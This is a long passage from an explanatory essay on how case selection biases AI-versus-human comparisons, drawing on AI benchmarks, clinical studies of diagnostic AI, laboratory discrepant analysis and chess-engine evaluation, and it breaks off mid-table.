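*Humanity's Last Exam* selected questions that AI models failed and expert reviewers approved. The project offered $500,000 in prizes for questions on academic subjects and tested each submission on several leading models. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. These went to human reviewers, and 2,500 were included in the exam. A multiple-choice question could go to review even if some models answered it correctly, as long as the models did worse on average than random guessing.

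Scores at release in early 2025 ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. The organisers write that these low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the few correct answers from the models used to screen questions to chance, since a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time. They also warn that small improvements near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The scores don't clearly show the extra disadvantage for the screening models that Phang and colleagues' work suggests. Grok 2, which wasn't used in the screening, scored 3.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were, scored 4.1% and 4.6%. Questions that four to six models all got wrong were probably hard for almost every model of that generation.

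The organisers also describe the low scores as a gap between AI and the "expert human frontier", but the published scores are for models only. Each question was written by someone who knew the answer, and was accepted only if the models failed to answer it. An expert in one subject would struggle with most of the others. The questions include one about how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports and another about the syllables of a Hebrew psalm. To measure the gap, other specialists would have to answer the questions in their own fields without seeing the authors' solutions.

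The effect of the screening on scores fades as models are replaced. The organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. By late 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had moved the full exam to its list of legacy evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, among the tests in the company's current index. Screening no longer lowers a current model's score by selecting questions that the same model failed, but any wrong answer keys that the reviewers missed would still lower it. Those keys would also account for a growing share of the model's apparent mistakes as it answered more of the sound questions correctly.

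Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam*. They chose 544 prompts that people find straightforward and would be surprised to see a leading model fail. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across four related prompts. The prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, most of which involve interpreting pictures, but using them to compare AI with people would be unfair because the researchers looked for questions that people find easy.

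### Comparisons on which experts agree

Some decisions, such as which of two research proposals is better, have no answer key, so a test of them has to take its answers from people. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built such a test at Anthropic for proposals in AI safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, while experienced researchers had an estimated accuracy of 77%.

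Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances in the test set, which left 92 pairs.

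To estimate human accuracy, they used the scores of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who hadn't talked to the researcher who set the answer. Often no single researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each proposal separately and checked which was higher. They excluded ties, which left 85 pairs of proposals. A more common measure, which needs one researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% accuracy but covers only 50 pairs.

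Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Filtering for agreement can raise the human score above the AI's even when people are no better than the AI. Suppose two doctors and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients, with independent errors, and the first doctor's answers are used as the answer key. The second doctor and the AI each match the key for 68 patients. If a researcher keeps only the patients on whom the two doctors agree, the second doctor's score rises to 100% and the AI's only to 76%.

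Baig and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by measuring human accuracy with researchers whose scores hadn't been used to decide which pairs to keep. In the example, a third doctor, whose answers hadn't been used to filter the key, would match it 76% of the time, the same as the AI. But they justified the filters by showing that they raised agreement among the same ten researchers, so the 77% may be somewhat too high for a new group.

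People may also share tastes that an AI doesn't. The filter keeps pairs that one researcher felt strongly about, and other researchers with a similar background may well feel the same way. The AI's lower score indicates a weakness if those shared tastes reflect good judgment, but if they are only a fashion in the field, the AI loses points for not following it. *TASTE* can't distinguish these two cases because its only standard is what the researchers preferred.

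The results for individual pairs show how strong the effect could be with a stricter filter. On 63 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers supported the answer, and on 16 pairs most contradicted it. A majority vote of those researchers would by definition score 100% on the 63 pairs and 0% on the 16, while Fable 5 scored 64% and 56%. A study that kept only the 63 pairs would therefore put humans 36 percentage points ahead, and one that kept only the 16 would put the AI 56 points ahead.

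### Why researchers filter for agreement anyway

Baig and colleagues looked for cases in which people agree, because the correct answer is unclear when they disagree. A rough calculation supports this choice. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher recognises it with the same probability, independently of the others. For two researchers to agree 53% of the time, each must be right about 62% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match a given researcher's preferences only about 62% of the time. A small test could hardly tell a good model from one that guesses at random, because their expected scores would differ by at most about 12 percentage points.

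With 77% agreement, a perfect judge would score about 87% by the same calculation. That leaves much more room to measure improvement, the test's main purpose. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and this comparison doesn't depend on the human score.

The comparison with people is less secure, because the researchers behind the 77% had discussed the proposals with a partner, while Fable 5 judged them alone. Microsoft did the reverse by forbidding its physicians to consult anyone and letting several AI panels pool their work. These differences in who could consult others are part of the reason AI looks far better than experts at diagnosis in one study and clearly worse at judging research in the other.

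The gap also depends on which pairs are in the test. Four proposals appear ten times each. Removing the pairs that contain them leaves 52. On those, human accuracy is about 70% and Fable 5's is 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. Both gaps are uncertain because there are so few pairs. On the full test, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about ±10 points.

Much of Fable 5's shortfall comes from 18 pairs in which both proposals answer the same question. When the question was visible, the model was right on 31% of these, compared with 69% of the other 74. The models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions to focus on the quality of the idea. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

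### Which side each rule favours

The direction of the bias is predictable for most ways of choosing cases, though its size isn't:

| Cases in the test | Side that usually gains |
|---|---|
| People got them wrong | AI |
| AI models got them wrong | People, and models unlike those used for screening |
| People find them easy | People |
| Experts agree on the answer | People, especially if the same experts supply the human score |
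| The cases are hard | Whichever side finds that kind of difficulty easier |

Anthropic's 129 research detours belong in the first row. Choosing items for difficulty can favor either people or AI, because computers can easily solve some chess puzzles that are hard for people, while language models can fail on pictures that people find trivial.

Combining equal numbers of human and AI failures to cancel the biases tends to make the two sides look equally good even when they aren't. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctors 80%, with independent errors. In 100 ordinary files, only the AI is right in 18, only the doctors are right in 8, and the two tie in 74. If a researcher instead draws 20 files that the doctors got wrong and 20 that the AI got wrong, the AI is right in 18 of the first 20 and the doctors are right in 16 of the second 20, so the AI's lead almost disappears. To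 recover the true result, the researcher would have to weight the two groups by how often the doctors and the AI fail in ordinary files, which can't be worked out from the 40 files.

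## Ordinary patients, sampled at random or by disagreement

A study that starts from all of a clinic's patients doesn't require guessing at such weights, because patients aren't selected based on the doctors' failures or the AI's. If the AI and the doctors are equally good, the AI should score 50%, counting each tie as half a win. The drawback is the amount of judging, since the AI and the doctor give the same advice in many ordinary cases, and a reviewer can spend 20 minutes on one only to confirm that both were right.

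Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, needed fewer reviews because they had every disagreement reviewed but only a sample of the agreements. They then used sampling weights to estimate the result for all the patients.

### 461 visits to an online clinic

Cedars-Sinai Connect is an urgent-care clinic that patients visit through an app. An AI system made by K Health asks the patient about 25 questions in a text chat lasting around five minutes. It combines the answers with the patient's medical record and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A physician then talks to the patient by video and makes the decisions. Physicians had to scroll down to read the AI's suggestions, and nobody knows how often they did.

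The comparison had four steps:

1. A program checked whether the physician's decisions matched the AI's suggestions. The two had to agree on the type of diagnosis, the drugs and doses, the kinds of laboratory test and the referrals. Of 461 visits in June and July 2024, 262 matched and 199 didn't.
2. Reviewers took all 199 disagreements and 85 of the agreements, drawn at random.
3. Two experienced physicians independently scored the AI's advice and the doctor's decisions in each case as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their scores were more than one level apart, a third physician joined them, and after a discussion each recorded a final score.
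4. Each disagreement counted once. Each reviewed agreement counted 3.08 times, because 85 agreements stood for 262.

The AI's advice scored better than the doctor's decisions in 20.8% of visits, worse in 11.3%, and the same in 67.9%. If each tie counts as half a win, the AI's win rate is 55%.

The same data can produce very different figures, depending on which visits one counts:

| Visits counted | AI better | Equal | Doctor better |
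|---|---|---|---|
| All 461, with weights | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| The 284 reviewed, without weights | 34% | 48% | 18% |
| The 199 disagreements | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Those with unequal scores | 65% | – | 35% |
| Those where the doctor's decisions were inadequate or potentially harmful | 74% | 24% | 1% |
| Those where the AI's advice was inadequate or potentially harmful | 1% | 36% | 63% |

(The second and third rows assume that the scores were equal whenever the AI and the doctor agreed, which is probably close to the truth.)

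A patient who wonders whether the AI would have given better advice than the doctor needs the top row. The AI's advice was better in about one visit in five, worse in one in nine, and neither better nor worse in the rest. A clinic considering a rule for disagreements, such as asking the doctor to think again, needs the third row. When either the AI or the doctor did better, it was the AI 65% of the time. A headline that the AI "beats doctors 65% of the time" would be wrong, because that figure leaves out the two-thirds of visits in which neither did better.

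The last two rows show how much selecting patients by the doctors' failures, or by the AI's, would bias the result. Selecting by disagreement biases it less because it treats both sides alike. It exaggerates the lead of whichever side is better, but it doesn't create a lead for an AI that is only as good as the doctors.

The reviewed agreements also helped measure how often the AI and the doctors failed together. In about 5% of visits, both the AI's advice and the doctor's decisions were inadequate or potentially harmful. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 3%.

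Nearly two-thirds of the AI's net lead came from visits for urinary symptoms, which made up about a fifth of visits. The AI did better in 40.8% of these visits and the doctors in 9.2%.

For respiratory symptoms, which accounted for most visits, the figures were much closer, at 15.9% and 11.7%. The reviewers most often criticized the doctors for skipping useful tests or prescribing treatment without them, such as not ordering a urine test for a patient with repeated infections. If that habit explains most of the AI's lead, the lead is real, but a simple reminder to doctors might achieve much of the same improvement.

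### What the weights can't repair

Sampling weights make the 284 reviewed visits representative of the 461, but not of the clinic's 1,023 visits for acute symptoms in the same period.

The largest group of missing visits is the 290 in which patients had symptoms the study didn't cover. Zeltzer and colleagues decided in advance to include only respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, because earlier work had shown that the AI was accurate on them. This is a sensible way to test a tool that a clinic will use only for those symptoms, but it gives little evidence of how well the AI would perform on a headache or a rash.

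Another 133 visits were excluded because the AI had withheld its advice. When it can't determine whether a patient needs an emergency department, it suggests only that the doctor consider sending the patient there. That is probably good design, but a doctor can't withhold a decision in the same way. Of the 461 visits, the AI did better in about 96 and the doctors in about 52, a lead of 44. If the doctors had led by 44 in the 133 excluded visits, or about a third of them, the AI's overall lead would have disappeared.

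Laboratory tests raise the same problem when they give an unclear result. The FDA's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests warns that discarding such results will probably bias the estimates. One option it gives is to calculate the estimates twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Here, one could count the 133 visits first as ties and then as losses for the AI. The AI would do better in 16% of visits either way, while the doctors would do better in 9% under the first count and 31% under the second.

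The reviewers also knew which advice came from the AI, because its suggestions were formatted differently from the doctors' notes. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the reviewing. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation, but they had to rely on the reviewers' scores. More than half of the disagreements needed a third reviewer, so the scoring left much to opinion. The scale may also have helped the AI, because an "optimal" score required treatment in line with medical guidelines, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into its system.

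Some doctors in the study may have read the AI's advice and followed it, which would have biased the comparison against the AI by turning some of its wins into ties.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis is a laboratory method that retests only the samples on which two tests disagree. It has no sampling weights because it retests none of the samples on which they agree. The method was popular for evaluating DNA tests for infectious diseases, which laboratories compared with culture, or trying to grow the microbe from a sample. If culture misses some infections, a better test that detects them will seem to give false positives. Retesting the disagreements looks like a fair way to credit the new test for those detections.

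The FDA's guidance illustrates the problem with invented results for 220 patients. A laboratory runs a new test and an older one on every patient, then uses a perfect third test on the 9 patients on whom they disagree. Where the two tests agree, the laboratory assumes that both are right.

| New test | Older test | Patients | Patients with the disease | Patients counted as having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
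| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 220 | 51 | 46 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 patients with the disease, or 86%. Under discrepant analysis, it appears to find 45 of 46, or 98%. Most of the difference comes from six patients whom both tests missed, because the laboratory counts them as healthy without rechecking them.

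The method can only make the new test look better, because a retest can turn disagreements into agreements while the existing agreements stay as they are. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement between the tests. In this example, tossing a coin for each of the 9 disagreements would raise it from 96% to about 98% on average.

Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, raises the more basic objection that the new test's own result helps determine which patients get a recheck, and therefore who counts as ill.

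The size of the error depends on how accurate all three tests are and, according to *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, on how many of the samples are abnormal. The second factor matters for ordinary patients because few of them have a serious disease.

The alternatives to discrepant analysis also produce errors. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, compared several methods for use when no perfect test is available, and found discrepant analysis preferable in some situations. In the FDA's example, discrepant analysis gives the closer estimate of the share of healthy patients the new test correctly clears. The correct figure is 99.4%, discrepant analysis gives 100%, and treating the older test as the truth gives 97.2%. But treating the older test as the truth gives the closer estimate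 of the share of ill patients detected. The correct figure is 86%, discrepant analysis gives 98%, and treating the older test as the truth gives 91%.

The disagreements show exactly how many more patients the new test gets right. Among the 9 patients on whom the tests disagree, the new test is right for 8 and the older test for 1, so the new test gets 7 more of the 220 patients right. Patients on whom the tests agree can't change that difference. But the disagreements greatly exaggerate the relative difference in errors. The older test makes eight times as many errors as the new one among those 9 patients, but over all 220 it makes 15 errors and the new test makes 8.

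The FDA says a laboratory must also recheck at least some of the agreements to learn how often both tests fail. It may have to recheck many. If it rechecked a random fifth of the 171 patients with two negative results, it would have about a one in four chance of finding none of the six missed cases. If it found one, that patient would count as five. The online clinic's weighted results have the same weakness, since one serious shared mistake among the 85 agreements counts as three.

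All of this assumes a perfect third test, but in comparisons of AI with doctors, the third test is usually another doctor. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports that the third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements (64%), close to the AI's 65% at the online clinic, but its investigators declined to treat the third test as decisive.

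### Emergency patients drawn at random

A random sample of patients needs no weighting. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used one from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It compared OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024 and long since replaced by stronger ones, with two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training). All three listed possible diagnoses for the same 76 patients, using the same written records.

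They did so at three stages of each patient's care. At triage, the records contained little more than a nurse's note and the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. After the emergency physician's examination, the records also included scans, laboratory results and the physician's notes. The last stage was admission to a ward or intensive care. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

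| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better physician about 42. At admission, the figures were 62 and 60. These gaps are much smaller than the one on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s puzzles, where Microsoft's system led by 66 percentage points, although the models and working conditions were different.

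The two physicians are close to a full second-human control, but with only two, the comparison depends heavily on who they were. At admission, they were 7 patients apart, while o1 was only 2 ahead of the better one.

These percentages only narrow o1's win rate over the better physician at triage to between 12% and 45%, counting ties as failures. At the low end, o1 would have been right about 9 patients whom the physician got wrong, and never the reverse. At the high end, it would have been right about 34 such patients and wrong about 25 whom the physician got right. A table of how often each was right when the other was wrong would give the exact win rate and show whether they could usefully check each other's work.

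The random draw was also limited to patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). Like the journal's puzzles, these cases can't show how often the AI would raise false alarms about people well enough to go home.

The narrowing gap at admission is hard to interpret. By then the records contained the treating doctors' assessments, so o1 and the two physicians could often read those doctors' diagnoses, which would tend to lead them to the same answer. The gap may have narrowed for that reason, or because the AI's advantage is greatest when information is scarce.

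### Did the graders know which lists came from the AI?

Two other physicians graded the lists. To hide each answer's source, the researchers reduced it to a ranked list of at most five diagnoses and used a language model to spell out abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 of the disguised lists with the originals and found that 99 had kept their meaning.

The graders also guessed the source of each list. One guessed correctly for 15.2% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. The other guessed correctly for 3.1% and couldn't tell for 94.4%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, and for most lists it evidently did. But if both of the first grader's percentages refer to all the lists, that grader guessed wrongly for only about 1%, and more than nine in ten of their guesses were right. Something in those lists revealed their source, although there were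 too few of them to explain the whole gap at triage unless they were graded with a strong bias.

The graders knew how each case ended because they had also read the patient's full record to establish the final diagnosis. They gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before settling their differences. Since all the lists were graded the same way, this probably added noise rather than favouring o1.

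Outside experts mostly praised the design but questioned what it measured. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the physicians were writing second opinions, not making decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wanted to know which patients the model got wrong. An average of 67% could hide errors concentrated among older patients or people who don't speak English.

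### Long lists and borrowed baselines

The most quoted result from the same paper came from five written cases about how to manage a patient's treatment, not from the emergency patients. On these cases, o1-preview, an early version of o1, had a median score of 89%, while physicians with their usual reference tools had a median of 34%. The commentator allenlimd raised two objections to this comparison in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, also in a letter to *Science*, which had published the paper.

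The scoring rewards long answers. A question about unexplained weight loss has 19 points spread over 22 items, with no deduction for recommending unnecessary tests. A doctor who names the six most useful tests might get a third of the points, while a model that lists everything gets nearly all of them. In another experiment in the paper, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

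This objection is reasonable, but length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, and its median score on the same five cases was only 42%. Either o1-preview's answers were better as well as longer, or its graders were more generous.

The other objection concerns that possibility. The physicians' answers came from an earlier study, and different people had graded them. The summary by allenlimd goes too far in suggesting that the physicians had faced different cases, because o1-preview answered the same five. But using different graders could by itself change the scores. The researchers could easily test this by mixing the old human answers with the new AI ones and having the same graders score them all without knowing the source.

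Neither objection weakens the emergency experiment much, because the physicians took part alongside o1 and nobody could list more than five diagnoses. The cap doesn't remove the problem entirely, since a physician who names two diagnoses has fewer chances to be right than a model that names five. allenlimd regards this experiment as the strongest in the paper, but calls o1 and the physicians equivalent at admission. With 76 patients, the 2.7-point difference between o1 and the better physician has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so the data can't establish equivalence. Brodeur and colleagues had apparently not published a reply by early December 2026.

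### What a matched baseline has to match

Random selection makes the choice of cases fair, but a fair comparison also requires comparable conditions for the people and the AI. The main conditions are information, time, tools, expertise and incentives. The two medical studies handled these very differently.

In the emergency experiment, the physicians and o1 had the same information, but at the online clinic, the doctors could talk to the patient, while the AI had only the chat and the medical record. Patients sometimes told the doctor something that contradicted the chat, and the reviewers cited this as one of the main reasons when a doctor did better than the AI. The doctors could also see the AI's advice, so the study in effect compared the AI alone with doctors who could use it.

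People and models can't literally have equal time, because a model may finish in seconds. Researchers can give people enough time, or at least report how much they had, but few do. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 published benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 report a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit.

Expertise matters as much as time. The two physicians in Boston specialised in internal medicine, so they were well suited to patients on a medical ward but perhaps less suited to triage, which emergency staff do every day. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited, or to explain why there is no baseline.

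Incentives are the hardest to match. Each physician in Boston wrote more than 200 lists, and could easily have become careless because no patient's treatment depended on them. A doctor at the online clinic was responsible for a real patient who might have been hoping for antibiotics, and could have been tempted to give in and prescribe them. A model doesn't face these incentives in quite the same way.

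How closely the AI's and the doctors' conditions should match depends on the question. If researchers want to know whether a model reasons better than a doctor from the same facts, they should give both the same records, as Brodeur's team did. If a clinic wants to know whether patients would get better advice from the AI than from its doctors, it should let the doctors work as they normally do, with their conversations, reference books and time pressure. The online clinic's study is closer to the second design, although its doctors also had access to the AI.

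A large and representative sample can't make up for a missing baseline. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. It treated the emergency physicians' urgency ratings as the correct answers, and the best models matched them for 61.7% of patients. Under this rule an AI can never do better than the physicians, because every disagreement counts as the AI's mistake. By this measure, the best models were as good as a colleague if a second physician would also have matched the first for about 62% of patients, but far behind if the second physician would have matched 85%. A second-human control on a few hundred of the patients would measure how often physicians agree.

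## Chess, where a computer can score every move

In chess, a computer can supply the answer key, so it doesn't have to come from the people being tested, as it did in the Thessaloniki study. The record of a game also contains the whole position before each move, so an AI can face almost the same problem as the player, apart from the time pressure and nerves. A chess program can also score the moves the player rejected, whereas in medicine nobody sees how the other treatment would have turned out.

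Chess programs, or engines, are now far stronger than any person. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Elo ratings of 3652 and 3444 for two of the best, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, on a list that ranks engines. Elo ratings summarise players' results, and someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, counting each draw as half a win. Very few people have ever been rated above 2800, although ratings from separate pools of players aren't strictly comparable.

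### From evaluations to blunders

A chess engine searches possible continuations and gives each position an evaluation, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The loss of a move is the difference between the evaluations after the best move and after the move played. A blunder is a move with a large loss, but researchers use different thresholds.

The same loss can be serious or trivial. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, convert evaluations into chances of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

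win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Losing a pawn in an equal position lowers a player's chances from 50% to 41%. Losing a pawn when ten pawns ahead lowers them only from 97.5% to 96.5%. An average in centipawns would count both errors equally.

An evaluation is still an estimate, whereas an endgame tablebase is a database of solved positions. Programmers build it backwards from finished games, working out whether best play from each position with only a few pieces leads to a win, a draw or a loss. Tablebases for up to six pieces, including the kings, are fairly manageable in size, but one for seven takes up more than 100 terabytes.

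### When an engine picks the positions it will play

Suppose a researcher runs an engine over 10,000 moves from human games and keeps the positions where the human's move scored at least a pawn below the engine's choice. The engine then plays those positions, and the researcher uses its own evaluations to judge who did better, so the engine wins all of them. Even a program that gave every legal move a random but fixed score would find thousands of human "errors" and beat the human on each one.

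Such a collection also includes sound moves that the engine wrongly flagged as errors. Suppose the players went wrong in 500 of the 10,000 positions. The engine flags 450 of these errors, but it also flags 2% of the 9,500 sound moves, which adds 190 positions. By the engine's own scoring, its move is better than the player's in all 640 positions. A perfect judge would rate it better in at most 450, or 70%.

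This problem is worse with stronger players. If they had made only 100 errors, the same engine would flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 198 sound moves, so more than two-thirds of the "human mistakes" in the collection would be the engine's errors. This is a realistic worry when the engine and the players are of similar strength. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares players, move by move, with an engine about as strong as they are, and finds that departing from the engine's choice can lead to better play.

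The remedy is to have a much stronger engine score both moves, or to use a tablebase where one exists. The engine under test can then lose the comparison. A stronger engine also makes fewer errors in evaluating moves, though it may share some with the engine under test. For example, the network that Stockfish 16 uses to evaluate positions was trained on evaluations from an earlier version of Stockfish. A tablebase is always right about the result with best play.

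But better scoring doesn't remove selection on human error. A researcher who uses a tablebase to select only positions in which a player really did throw away a win or a draw still needs a second-human control.

### Every endgame decision, good and bad

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) started from all eligible decisions instead of known mistakes. They used a tablebase to label errors because an engine's labels would mix the players' mistakes with peculiarities of the engine's evaluations. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

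Their data came from about 200 million online games between amateurs and a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They took every position with at most six pieces, except those where the player to move was already lost and so couldn't blunder. This left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players.

Their main measure of difficulty is the blunder potential β, the share of legal moves in a position that are blunders. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then

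blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The formula fits the data quite well with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, it gives blunder rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. When nine-tenths are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%. So a great player in a dangerous position can be more likely to err than an amateur in a safe one. In the tournament data, players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

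Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict blunders among the amateurs, using a sample in which half the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from the difficulty of the position were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to difficulty didn't help. Skill became more useful only when they held the exact position fixed. Accuracy was then 62% for the player's rating, 54% for time and 63% for both.

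Skill still matters in chess. A player rated 1800 nearly always beats one rated 1200, but the advantage builds up over many moves and is hard to see in any single one, so a collection of human errors is mostly a collection of dangerous positions. Other people would find those positions dangerous too, which limits how well a second human would do on them. An AI might not find them dangerous, and a program with a tablebase would get every one of them right.

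In a few common endgames, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. A test made up only of these positions would make weaker players appear to understand endgames better. Anderson and colleagues could detect this reversal because the most common positions occur thousands of times in their data. This repetition almost provides a second-human control, since a researcher who has a player's mistake in one of these positions can look up how often others with the same rating made it.

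Perfect answers are available only for the last stage of a chess game. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) instead measures human mistakes in Lichess games using Stockfish, whose scores are imperfect but available for positions with any number of pieces.

### Ranking the world champions

In *Computers choose* (2006), Guid and Bratko tried to find the strongest player in history by having the engine Crafty analyse world champions' moves in their title matches. They ranked the champions by how far, on average, their moves fell short of Crafty's choices. The average includes good moves as well as bad, so this isn't selection on human error. But Crafty had a lower rating than many of the players it was scoring, and the "human mistakes" an engine finds are most likely to be its own when it is weaker than the player. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis doubted that a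 version of Crafty could determine how strong a champion was. Guid, Perez and Bratko later addressed the objection.

A weak engine can still rank players correctly if its misjudgements add about the same amount to each player's measured loss. Suppose champion A's true average loss is 5 centipawns per move and champion B's is 10. If the engine's misjudgements add 8 to each, A still ranks first. But if A often plays sacrifices that the engine undervalues, the misjudgements might add 12 to A's average and only 4 to B's. B would then rank first, with an average of 14 to A's 17.

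ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* reports that the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot later repeated the exercise on 26,000 games, using Stockfish on a supercomputer. That largely answers the objection about engine strength, but the champions still faced different positions. A player who seeks quiet positions has fewer chances to go wrong, a problem that ChessBase's *The quality of play at the Candidates* also raises about a modern tournament. Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this by estimating how complex each position was. The results of Anderson and colleagues suggest that this correction matters a great deal, since differences in difficulty can easily outweigh differences in skill.

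*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) rates players by the quality of their moves, as judged by an engine that is ideally far stronger than they are. The engine scores all the reasonable moves in each position, and a statistical model estimates how likely a player is to choose each one. The model has one parameter for how sensitive the player is to small differences between moves and another for how consistently the player avoids large losses. Regan and Haworth fitted it to tournament games by players with known Elo ratings, so that they could estimate a rating from a set of moves. Because the model takes account of the alternatives, it predicts few errors when every other move is obviously bad and more when several moves look similar. The ratings matched the Elo scale closely and showed little or no inflation over the decades. The engine only scores moves and isn't one of the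 competitors, so using its scores as the standard doesn't guarantee it a win.

A cruder method counts how often a player chooses the engine's top-ranked move, which penalises people for choosing other moves that are just as good. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested QUEEN, a chess model with one of Leela's networks built into it, on 1,000 positions that each had at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN's move differed from that network's in 538 of them.

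### Whose mistake starts a puzzle?

Many tests of chess AI use puzzles from Lichess, which had about 6.1 million of them by July 2026. Lichess made them by going through 600 million computer-analysed games and re-examining the interesting positions with Stockfish. At each step of a solution, one move is considerably better than any other, except that any checkmate counts in mate-in-one puzzles.

A puzzle usually starts with a mistake by the solver's opponent. Lichess stores the position from before the opponent's move, plays that move, and asks for the reply. In one of its samples, Black moves the king from e8 to d7, and White can then force checkmate in two moves. Lichess also groups puzzles by size of advantage, and its *Puzzle Themes* describes the largest group, 2.4 million "crushing" puzzles, as chances to spot the opponent's blunder. An older generator also searched for significant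 mistakes, such as a move that changed the evaluation from −5 to +4, according to Clarke's *How training puzzles are generated*.

When an AI solves a Lichess puzzle, it takes over from the opponent of the player who blundered, and that opponent may well have found the right reply in the game. Selection on human error therefore doesn't bias a comparison between the AI and the opponent, though it would bias a comparison with the player who blundered. The comparison with the opponent is still uneven, because the puzzle format reveals that there is something to find, and a player gets no such hint during a game. People who solve puzzles on Lichess get the same hint. The site treats each of their attempts as a game between the person and the puzzle and rates both, which gives a much better matched baseline.

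A small change to this method brings back selection on human error. Buffett's *Generating Chess Puzzles Fast with Rust and Stockfish* describes puzzles meant for practice in spotting blunders. Each puzzle offers two moves, the best one and the blunder someone played. This is sensible for practice, but it means the original player chose the wrong move in every position.

Researchers can also select puzzles by what an engine gets right. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) discards any puzzle in which Leela's network gives one of the solver's correct moves a probability below 50%, so the network solves every puzzle that remains. This isn't a problem for that paper, because it studies how the network finds correct moves, not how often.

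### Puzzle scores and playing strength

A program that solves more puzzles usually plays better, but not always. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks to imitate Stockfish's evaluations without searching through future moves. They tested them and several other programs on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and also had the programs play a tournament against each other:

| Program | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
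|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | 100% | 2935 |
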